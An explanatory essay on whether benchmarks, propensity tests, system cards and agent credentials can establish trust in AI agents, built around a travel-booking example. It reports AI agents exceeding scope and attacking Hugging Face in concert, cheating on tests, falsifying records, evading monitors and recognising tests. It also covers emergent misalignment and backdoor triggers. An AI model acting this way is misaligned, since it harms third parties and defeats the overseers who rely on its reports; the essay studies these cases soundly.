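Runs of the same task are often not independent in this sense, because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

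Two agents that both score 90% can fail in different ways. One might have a 10% chance of failing on any trip. The other might always manage nine kinds of trip in ten and always fail on the tenth, such as trips that require a visa. Over five trips of randomly chosen kinds, both have the same 59% chance of a perfect record. But the second agent is much easier to use safely, because a cardholder who discovers its weakness can book those trips herself, whereas she can't tell which trips the first agent will fail on.

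Real agents seem to be a mixture of the two. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of a larger set of 87 tasks. The agent passed 19.3% of individual runs, and it passed 13.8% of the tasks on all five runs. If its chance of passing had been 19.3% on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all five times, so most of its successes came from tasks it could do dependably. Still, of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

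People who judge an agent only by the tasks it passed on one run will also tend to overrate it. It passed some of those tasks by luck, so its average on them will fall when it tries again. Sediqin and colleagues found this drop for every agent. However, five runs are too few to measure consistency well. In the larger set, 25.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks changed band, but 46% did when the researchers repeated 50 of the same tasks in a separate round.

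METR expresses an agent's dependability in terms of how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Neither is the time an agent can work alone. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Blockchain News reported that the 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes.

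Booking the conference trip would take the cardholder about three hours. If trips were like METR's tasks, she could expect Claude Mythos Preview to get about four in five right. That is impressive, but she might still not want to give it her card at that success rate. She would probably prefer to know its 99% horizon, the length of task it could be expected to complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones.

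If a model's success rate follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of task length, and is 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, a rough calculation puts it at 99% for tasks of about four minutes. That estimate is sensitive to noise in the recorded times people took to do the tasks. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. With those corrections, the same calculation gives about 17 minutes. Neither figure is reliable, but both are far below 16 hours.

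The published horizons are uncertain too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) task set take a person eight hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### From the test to the trip

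Even a dependable score is an average over the benchmark's tasks, and the cardholder's trips may be a different mixture. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, describe trustworthiness in use as an average weighted by how often each situation occurs there:

performance in use = sum over all situations of (frequency of the situation in use × performance in that situation)

Suppose an agent gets 95% of simple trips right and 50% of trips that need a visa. If 80% of a benchmark's trips are simple and the rest need a visa, the agent scores 86%. A cardholder who needs a visa for 60% of her trips can expect it to get only 68% of them right. She can calculate this if the benchmark's makers publish separate results for each kind of trip, but not if they publish only a single score or didn't test trips that need a visa.

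Qi and colleagues also rated the coverage of seven well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, a test of tasks on websites. In their judgement, none of the seven had operational limits, social context or the seriousness of the consequences as a main target, though all three matter to someone spending her employer's money.

METR's tasks differ from booking a trip in similar ways. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR as saying that the tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize a mistake. Booking a trip involves airlines and hotels with their own interests, a fixed budget, and fares that may not be refundable. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks,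 and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update for METR, published in November. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Planning a trip is much easier than designing such tests, but choosing between a cheap hotel and a convenient one also takes some judgement.

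In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI and Google's published figures on their own AI use that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He also says that the length of tasks agents could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This is evidence against treating a time horizon as a forecast for every kind of work. It is weaker evidence about booking travel, which is more routine than research.

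### Flawed tests and impressions

Witkin concludes that it is hard to know what, if anything, we can learn from METR's benchmark. A defender of benchmarks can reply that the cardholder has to decide on some basis, and that a flawed test may still be better than her impression of a demonstration or a friend's recommendation. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified partly supports this. The company says the benchmark gave "a strong signal of capability progress" after its release, although many of the faulty tests must have been there from the beginning. While scores were low, a few dozen impossible problems made little difference to comparisons between models, because they lowered every model's score.

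A flawed test is still useful if competent agents pass it more often than incompetent ones. Suppose half the AI travel agents on the market are competent, and 80% of these pass a certain benchmark, compared with 30% of the rest. Passing then raises the probability that an agent is competent from 50% to 73%, whereas a demonstration that every agent can complete leaves it at 50%. If faults in the test reduce the pass rate of competent agents to 50% and don't affect the others, passing still raises the probability to 63%. But if competent agents pass at the original 80% and 70% of incompetent agents also pass because they have memorised the answers, the probability rises only to 53%. In this example, a test that is too strict is more informative than one whose answers have leaked.

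The cardholder could also run her own test. She could take trips she has already made, for which she knows what a good booking looks like, and have the agent plan each one several times in the app she intends to use, stopping before payment. This would avoid most of the problems with the harness and the choice of tasks, but the sample would be small. By Jøsang and Ismail's formula, five successes out of five give an estimated success rate of 6/7, or 0.86, and she would need 18 successes without a failure to reach 0.95. A public benchmark can include hundreds of tasks, so it can show differences between agents that are too small to detect in a handful of trials.

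## Can tests show what an agent will do outside them?

The cardholder's trial bookings could show that an agent can plan a trip within €2,000. They would show much less about whether it will stay within that limit when the last room near the conference costs more. That depends on its disposition, which the full socio-cognitive model divides into willingness and persistence. Researchers measure disposition with propensity evaluations, which test what a system tends to do when it has a choice.

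### How a propensity evaluation works

A tester builds a situation in which the agent could behave as wanted or not. For an agent that books travel, she might set a spending cap of €2,000 and connect a simulated hotel site where the only room left near the conference brings the total to €2,150. The payment tool accepts the higher amount, so only the agent's own behaviour keeps spending within the cap. The agent can ask the user, search further away, or pay. Because a model's output varies, the tester runs the scenario many times and counts the runs in which the agent pays. If it pays in 12 of 300 runs, the rate is 4%.

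She also has to decide what counts as a violation. An agent might reserve the expensive room with free cancellation and then ask the user to confirm. One tester might call that sensible and another overspending, so they would publish different violation rates for the same behaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an evaluation of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release. It put the model in simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it gets from others. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, in a smaller set of tests. In some runs Astra went ahead although its instructions ruled out anything not listed as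 in scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

These figures count only completed attacks, so a model that tried and failed would score the same as one that never tried. A lack of skill might partly explain GPT-5.5's zero and some of the difference between the other two. AISI also ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rates describe the model more than the product a customer would use.

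### A developer's own assessment

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Its alignment section covers whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model heeds warnings and whether it deceives users about its programming work or a broken search tool. It also includes a simulated deployment based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 tasks in this simulation.

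Unlike the hotel scenario, the simulation uses tasks that resemble real work, and enough of them for fairly rare behaviour to turn up. But a commentary on the card, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, objects that flags raised on mundane tasks can't support broad claims about a model's alignment. This is a reasonable objection, because the most damaging choices may arise in situations that ordinary programming work hardly ever produces. A ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since flags halve whether they fall from four to two or from 4,000 to 2,000.

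OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes an alignment evaluation whose results can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the travel agent stays within the cap in all 300 runs. It might still overspend occasionally, since a rare act can easily fail to turn up in 300 attempts. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. For *n* independent runs without a violation, the general rule is:

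highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. After 300 clean runs, Jøsang and Ismail's formula would give an estimated violation rate of 1/302, or about 0.33%. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% ceiling is low enough depends on how often the agent is used and how bad a violation is. A cardholder who takes five trips a year would face at most a 5% chance that the agent overspends at least once. A company whose agent books 100,000 trips a year could face 1,000 cases of overspending. To lower the ceiling to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. An act that never occurred in 54,000 independent runs, the size of OpenAI's simulation, would have a ceiling of about one in 18,000. That would be reassuring about overspending, but perhaps not about a worse violation,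 such as publishing a customer's passport.

The runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario often aren't. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent never varies within a scenario, the tester has only 30 observations and the ceiling is about 9.5%.

The other condition is that real use resembles the test. Suppose the agent never overspends on an ordinary trip, but overspends half the time when the conference hotel is full and its search tool is failing. If this combination occurs on 4% of real trips and never in the test, the agent overspends on 2% of real trips, twice the supposed ceiling. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem. After 3,000 clean runs the ceiling would fall to 0.1%, but the agent would still overspend on 2% of real trips.

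### When the agent recognises a test

A tester can add fully booked hotels and failing search tools to her scenarios, but it is harder to hide from the agent that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results don't apply to real use, however closely the hotels and prices match real ones.

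An agent might overspend on 5% of real trips but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 270 of the 300 runs, only the other 30 can reveal the overspending, and there is a 21% chance that all 30 show none. The tester would then report a ceiling of 1% on the overspending rate, though the actual rate is 5%. If the agent recognises every run, she will always report that ceiling.

Awareness of being tested can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. This would do little harm if researchers could identify every affected test run, because discarding a fifth of the 300 would raise the ceiling only from 1% to about 1.25%. But they may not be able to identify them all, and the scenarios with the most obvious temptation may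 also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

Later models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. He expects, by extrapolation rather than measurement, that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course.

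Researchers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning, but they miss whatever the model doesn't write down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness in Opus 4.8. It adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model, so they may have agreed because they shared its assumptions. The essay concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 5, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This verdict compares Opus 5 with earlier models, so it could carry over anything the earlier assessments missed.

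Agents don't always behave better when they recognise a test. An agent that takes a company for a simulation might attack it because it thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI acknowledged that this could have influenced some of Astra's behaviour, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. Knowing that an agent recognised a test therefore isn't enough to tell whether it would misbehave more or less often in use.

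### When cheating distorts a measure of competence

An agent's disposition can also spoil a test of its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

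The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

No method of counting cheating is clearly right. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails ten. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 86% if the tester discards the tasks it cheated on. Without cheating, it could have scored anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of those 30 tasks it was able to solve honestly. A tester who discards them also assumes that they were no harder than the rest, but an agent may well cheat most on the hard ones. In METR's case,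 discarding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The cardholder should prefer the method that counts cheating as failure, because a forged confirmation doesn't get her a hotel room. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it tried can't rely on that method, because it gives no credit for tasks the model cheated on but could have solved honestly. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula has separate terms for ability and disposition, but a test shows only their combined result. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a property of the model alone.

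OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had shared internal incidents with METR. METR found some reassurance in this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

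A developer might complain that its models can't win under this standard. METR's position makes sense, however, if the reason for the improvement matters. Training that removes the cause of cheating lowers the observed rate, and so does training that teaches a model to cheat only where monitors won't notice. The rate by itself can't distinguish them. METR says that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide. (METR's own report needed OpenAI's approval, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

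### The Hugging Face incident

Less than two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use.

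Many of these agents had received impossible tasks because of faults in the benchmark. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In the terms of the socio-cognitive model, they were very persistent but not willing to do the task as OpenAI needed it done.

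The incident shows how much a rate of misconduct can depend on circumstances. The 700 attackers were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched, but of 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. A test of single agents with nobody to talk to could have missed this tendency. The attackers also didn't decide independently, since they shared discoveries and gave one another assignments. Calculating a ceiling from clean runs therefore doesn't work for agents that can influence one another, because hundreds of them might commit violations at once after a long series of clean runs.

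These agents knew that OpenAI was testing them, and this didn't make them behave well. They misunderstood how the scorer worked and tried hard to satisfy it. In the cases METR examined, agents that considered falsifying the records of their actions wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR saw were all small, though it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. A propensity evaluation counts acts in records like these, so this kind of behaviour could corrupt the count.

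METR's investigation is limited evidence about disposition. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They didn't examine whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any removal that was important to the conclusions.

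One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack surprised someone who studies such systems professionally, so earlier test results had evidently not made it easy to foresee. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. That weakens the reassurance METR offered in June, unless OpenAI already knew about the boards.

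Testers can learn from such an event. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, has a section on unintended communication between agents. It also describes a test in which the model works on difficult ExploitGym problems and is supposed to leave alone a honeypot, a tempting target the testers planted. These tests cover circumstances the incident revealed, so they can't show that OpenAI has anticipated the next incident.

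An agent whose job is to break into software may still be a useful guide to one that books hotels, because impossible tasks and obstacles also occur in ordinary work. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research health spending in Australia. When it ran into obstacles, it gained access to several government systems. One held aggregated statistics, separate from records of individual claims.

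UA.News also reports that, in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's cybersecurity trials, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' permission. That is a rate of about 8%, with a plausible range of 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. AISI found that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set up. A cardholder would most want to know what her agent does in such conditions, because a fully booked city can also make her instructions impossible to follow.

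### The model that OpenAI didn't release

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists stronger alignment training and thresholds among the changes made in that period, so later models may have faced a stricter standard than earlier ones. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model described its work to users.

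Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But it could carry on without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked like an improvement in a test that measured only persistence.

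Measured disposition decided whether OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence that tests of disposition can work. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, but acted on the unfavourable results before customers could use it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Comparing two versions is also a fairly easy use of such tests. If both versions recognised tests about equally often, a worse result for the newer one is informative, even if neither result predicts how often it would misbehave in use.

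A sceptic can answer that the tests caught a model that misbehaved where testers could see it. A model just as inclined to exceed its limits, but better at recognising tests, might have passed. OpenAI's next release gives this argument some support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after resuming training of its most capable models without internet access. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

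OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was weak at honest reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better at this than the shelved model, but OpenAI compares it with GPT-6 Astra instead. The press report of the cancellation didn't name the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, so an outsider can't easily check how GPT-6.2 Astra does on them.

The tests could have caught a bad model in time and still miss others, because a pass and a failure are not equally informative. Suppose half of all new models would exceed their limits in use, and 60% of these fail a test, as do 10% of the rest. A failure then raises the probability that a model would exceed its limits to 86%, and a pass lowers it to 31%. If evaluation awareness reduces the share of bad models that fail to 20%, a failure still raises the probability to 67%, but a pass lowers it only to 47%. On these assumptions,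 OpenAI had a much better reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have had to trust the model after a pass.

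## What can training records and credentials establish?

Provenance records state where a model, its data or its test results came from. The developer usually writes them, and often nobody else can check them, which makes them harder to trust. A record of training might still seem a safer basis for trust than a test result, because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, but by then its training is over.

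### Who writes the records

The people who assemble a dataset may document where it came from and how they filtered it. If the dataset is public, anyone can check the documentation against it. A model card is the developer's own description of a model, typically covering its intended use, training data and known limits. Outsiders can criticise model cards and system cards, but can seldom inspect the data behind them. Many models have no model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had one.

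Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training content. For models already on the market, companies have until August 2027. They fill in a six-page form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Most of the form is about sources: public and private datasets, pages collected from the web, users' data, and synthetic data generated by AI models.

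The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since August 2026. Later that month, it wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate the model itself.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training data summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March they reported, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that the leading developers still hadn't published any. They found four from smaller developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss family of models, got 92.9% for transparency and Phi-4 got 33.3%. In the field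 for whether the developer trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

A high grade means that a company filled in the form well, which may not involve disclosing much. Bria 3.2 scored 100% for transparency in every section about data, but its developer used only licensed data, about which developers have to disclose little on the form. The grading procedure also didn't include comparing the documents with the data.

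California has required a similar summary since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Nobody could tell from such a list whether a model was trained on a particular hotel's prices or benchmark's questions. Orr's main objection is that even a more detailed list would not explain why the developer chose the data. For instance, companies don't disclose how their web crawlers select pages, and research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

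Some developers might be unable to fill in a detailed form correctly. The UK's data protection regulator examined leading developers for two years and found that many don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contain personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

### A credential from issue to verification

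A summary on a website is of little use to another piece of software that has to decide within seconds whether to deal with an agent. For that purpose, engineers have designed credentials, which are signed statements in a format that programs can read. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, propose a system in which an agent's credentials can cover its underlying model, training data sources, tools, abilities and legal compliance. It works as follows:

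1. The agent's operator creates a pair of digital keys for it. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The operator records the agent's identifier and public key on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. (A separate pair of keys lets the operator change this entry.)
2. The agent sends an issuer, an organisation that grants credentials, a signed list of claims about itself.
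3. The issuer examines the claims. It asks the operator to confirm that the agent is theirs, tries out the tools, and runs a benchmark. To identify the model, it looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text the agent produces, which works only if the model's output carries one.
4. The issuer writes its findings into a credential and signs it. The sample credential has a rating of 0.785 on a benchmark called AgentBench, a link to the full report, and a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code.
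5. A verifier, such as a hotel's booking agent, sends the agent a fresh random number. The agent returns the number with its credential and signs both. The verifier checks the agent's signature and the issuer's, the number, the expiry date, whether the credential belongs to this agent, and whether the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers.

If the agent's operator changes the benchmark score from 0.785 to 0.985, the issuer's signature no longer matches and the verifier rejects the credential. But the credential passes every check if the issuer wrote 0.985 without running the benchmark. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting a forgery accepted, but they assume that operators and issuers do their jobs properly, so the proof doesn't cover an issuer that lies or makes a mistake.

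The sample hash begins with e3b0c44, as does the hash that the same method gives for an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but an issuer could sign it and the signature would be valid. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptography can guarantee that a program got a report of rain in New York from a certain website, but not that it is raining there. They add that a trustworthy source is often good evidence that its data is correct, which is why the verifier's list of issuers matters.

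Even an accurate rating may not be the one a cardholder needs. The 0.785 rating is the average of four scores, including 0.89 for lateral thinking and 0.75 for using tools in a simulated web shop. The web shop score is clearly more relevant to booking a trip. The credential also has no field for the harness, although the linked report might describe it.

A credential can also be out of date. The operator might change the agent's prompt the day after the benchmark, and the signature would stay valid until the credential expired. To address this, Xu and colleagues add a live check, in which the verifier has the agent summarise a text, look up the date and calculate a hash. Passing is good evidence that the agent is running and its tools work. But the check doesn't repeat the benchmark, so an agent whose new prompt made it careless about cancellation terms would still pass.

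### Agent cards and registries

Agents in use today often offer less than this. Under A2A, a protocol from Google for communication between agents, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its identity and skills. The agent's operator writes the card, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to verify it. A card that advertises "visa support" therefore shows only that the operator claims the agent can provide it. The card is still useful for finding agents that might be suitable.

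*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds three public registries to A2A, one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their customers, and one for checks by third parties. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service, and most of the rest were placeholders.

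The feedback was worse. Between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated false identities. When Xiong and colleagues removed those reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left, against 15.8% on Ethereum. The remaining ratings aren't much help, because reviewers use scales that can't be compared and rarely tie a rating to a verifiable transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feedback registry, as it stands, "cannot function as a trust signal". Recording reviews permanently on a blockchain doesn't prevent people from submitting false ones.

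Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare agent cards, credentials and feedback with three other mechanisms that agent protocols use.

| Mechanism | What the trustor goes by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it |
| Brief | A signed credential | Depends on the issuer and can lag behind the agent's behaviour |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that the agent took an action or ran a program correctly | Expensive, and the action can still be harmful |
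| Stake | A deposit that is lost after misconduct | Somebody has to detect the misconduct, usually after the damage |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | False ratings and new identities |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Makes the agent less useful, and the limits can fail |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They compared designs and did not run an experiment, but Xiong and colleagues' results support the conclusion for ratings. Hu and Rong recommend stricter mechanisms for riskier actions. An agent card might be enough for a fare search, while a large non-refundable payment would require proof of what the agent did, tight limits and a deposit. Constraint differs from the other mechanisms because, as they point out, it substitutes for trust and doesn't measure it.

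Another approach condenses the evidence into a single score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a signed trust score between 0 and 1, which companies would issue much as credit bureaus rate borrowers. The specification is one person's draft, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, hosts it as work in progress, and it expires on 30 December 2026.

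The draft specifies the score's format, signature and time stamp, but by design, each issuer decides how to calculate the score. Two issuers could therefore give the same agent different scores. In the draft's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation (evidence about how it ran), 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. These average about 0.83, but the overall score is 0.78, and a reader can't tell how the issuer arrived at it. Hood recommends that a score used for a purchase be at most 30 seconds old. But the time stamp only shows when the score was calculated, so a score calculated ten seconds ago may be based on benchmark results that are months old.

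### Would a complete record reveal dispositions?

The records so far are incomplete. Even if a developer published everything, someone who read every training example might still fail to predict how the model would behave.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A careful reader of the training data would have expected insecure code from this model, but probably not malicious advice about everyday life.

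Betley and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. A form that records only where data came from wouldn't distinguish the two datasets, even though their effects were very different.

The rate was lower than 20% on a broader set of questions, and the model often answered normally. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code, in models much smaller than GPT-4o and at rates of up to 40%. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging for developers, but a reader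 of training records would have to know what came later in training as well as what went wrong earlier.

In another experiment, the training data looked harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

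Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from other models. Someone could read all these lists and find nothing wrong with them.

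The effect generally failed to appear when the model that wrote the numbers and the model that learned from them had different starting points. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Researchers designed these experiments to produce surprising effects, so they don't show how often such effects occur in ordinary training, let alone that every synthetic dataset carries a hidden disposition.

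A training record is more useful if it names the model that generated the training data. For the owl model, the content of the data was uninformative, but a reader who knew which model had generated it would have known what to investigate. The EU form has fields for the models that generated a developer's synthetic data. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the summary for SmolLM3, though otherwise good, lacked one of these fields and gave the information in another.

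A full record can also reveal something that tests miss. In a variant of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the marker was present, so a test without it would have found almost nothing. Someone who read the training data could have noticed the marker and repeated the test with it, although the data alone wouldn't have established the model's disposition.

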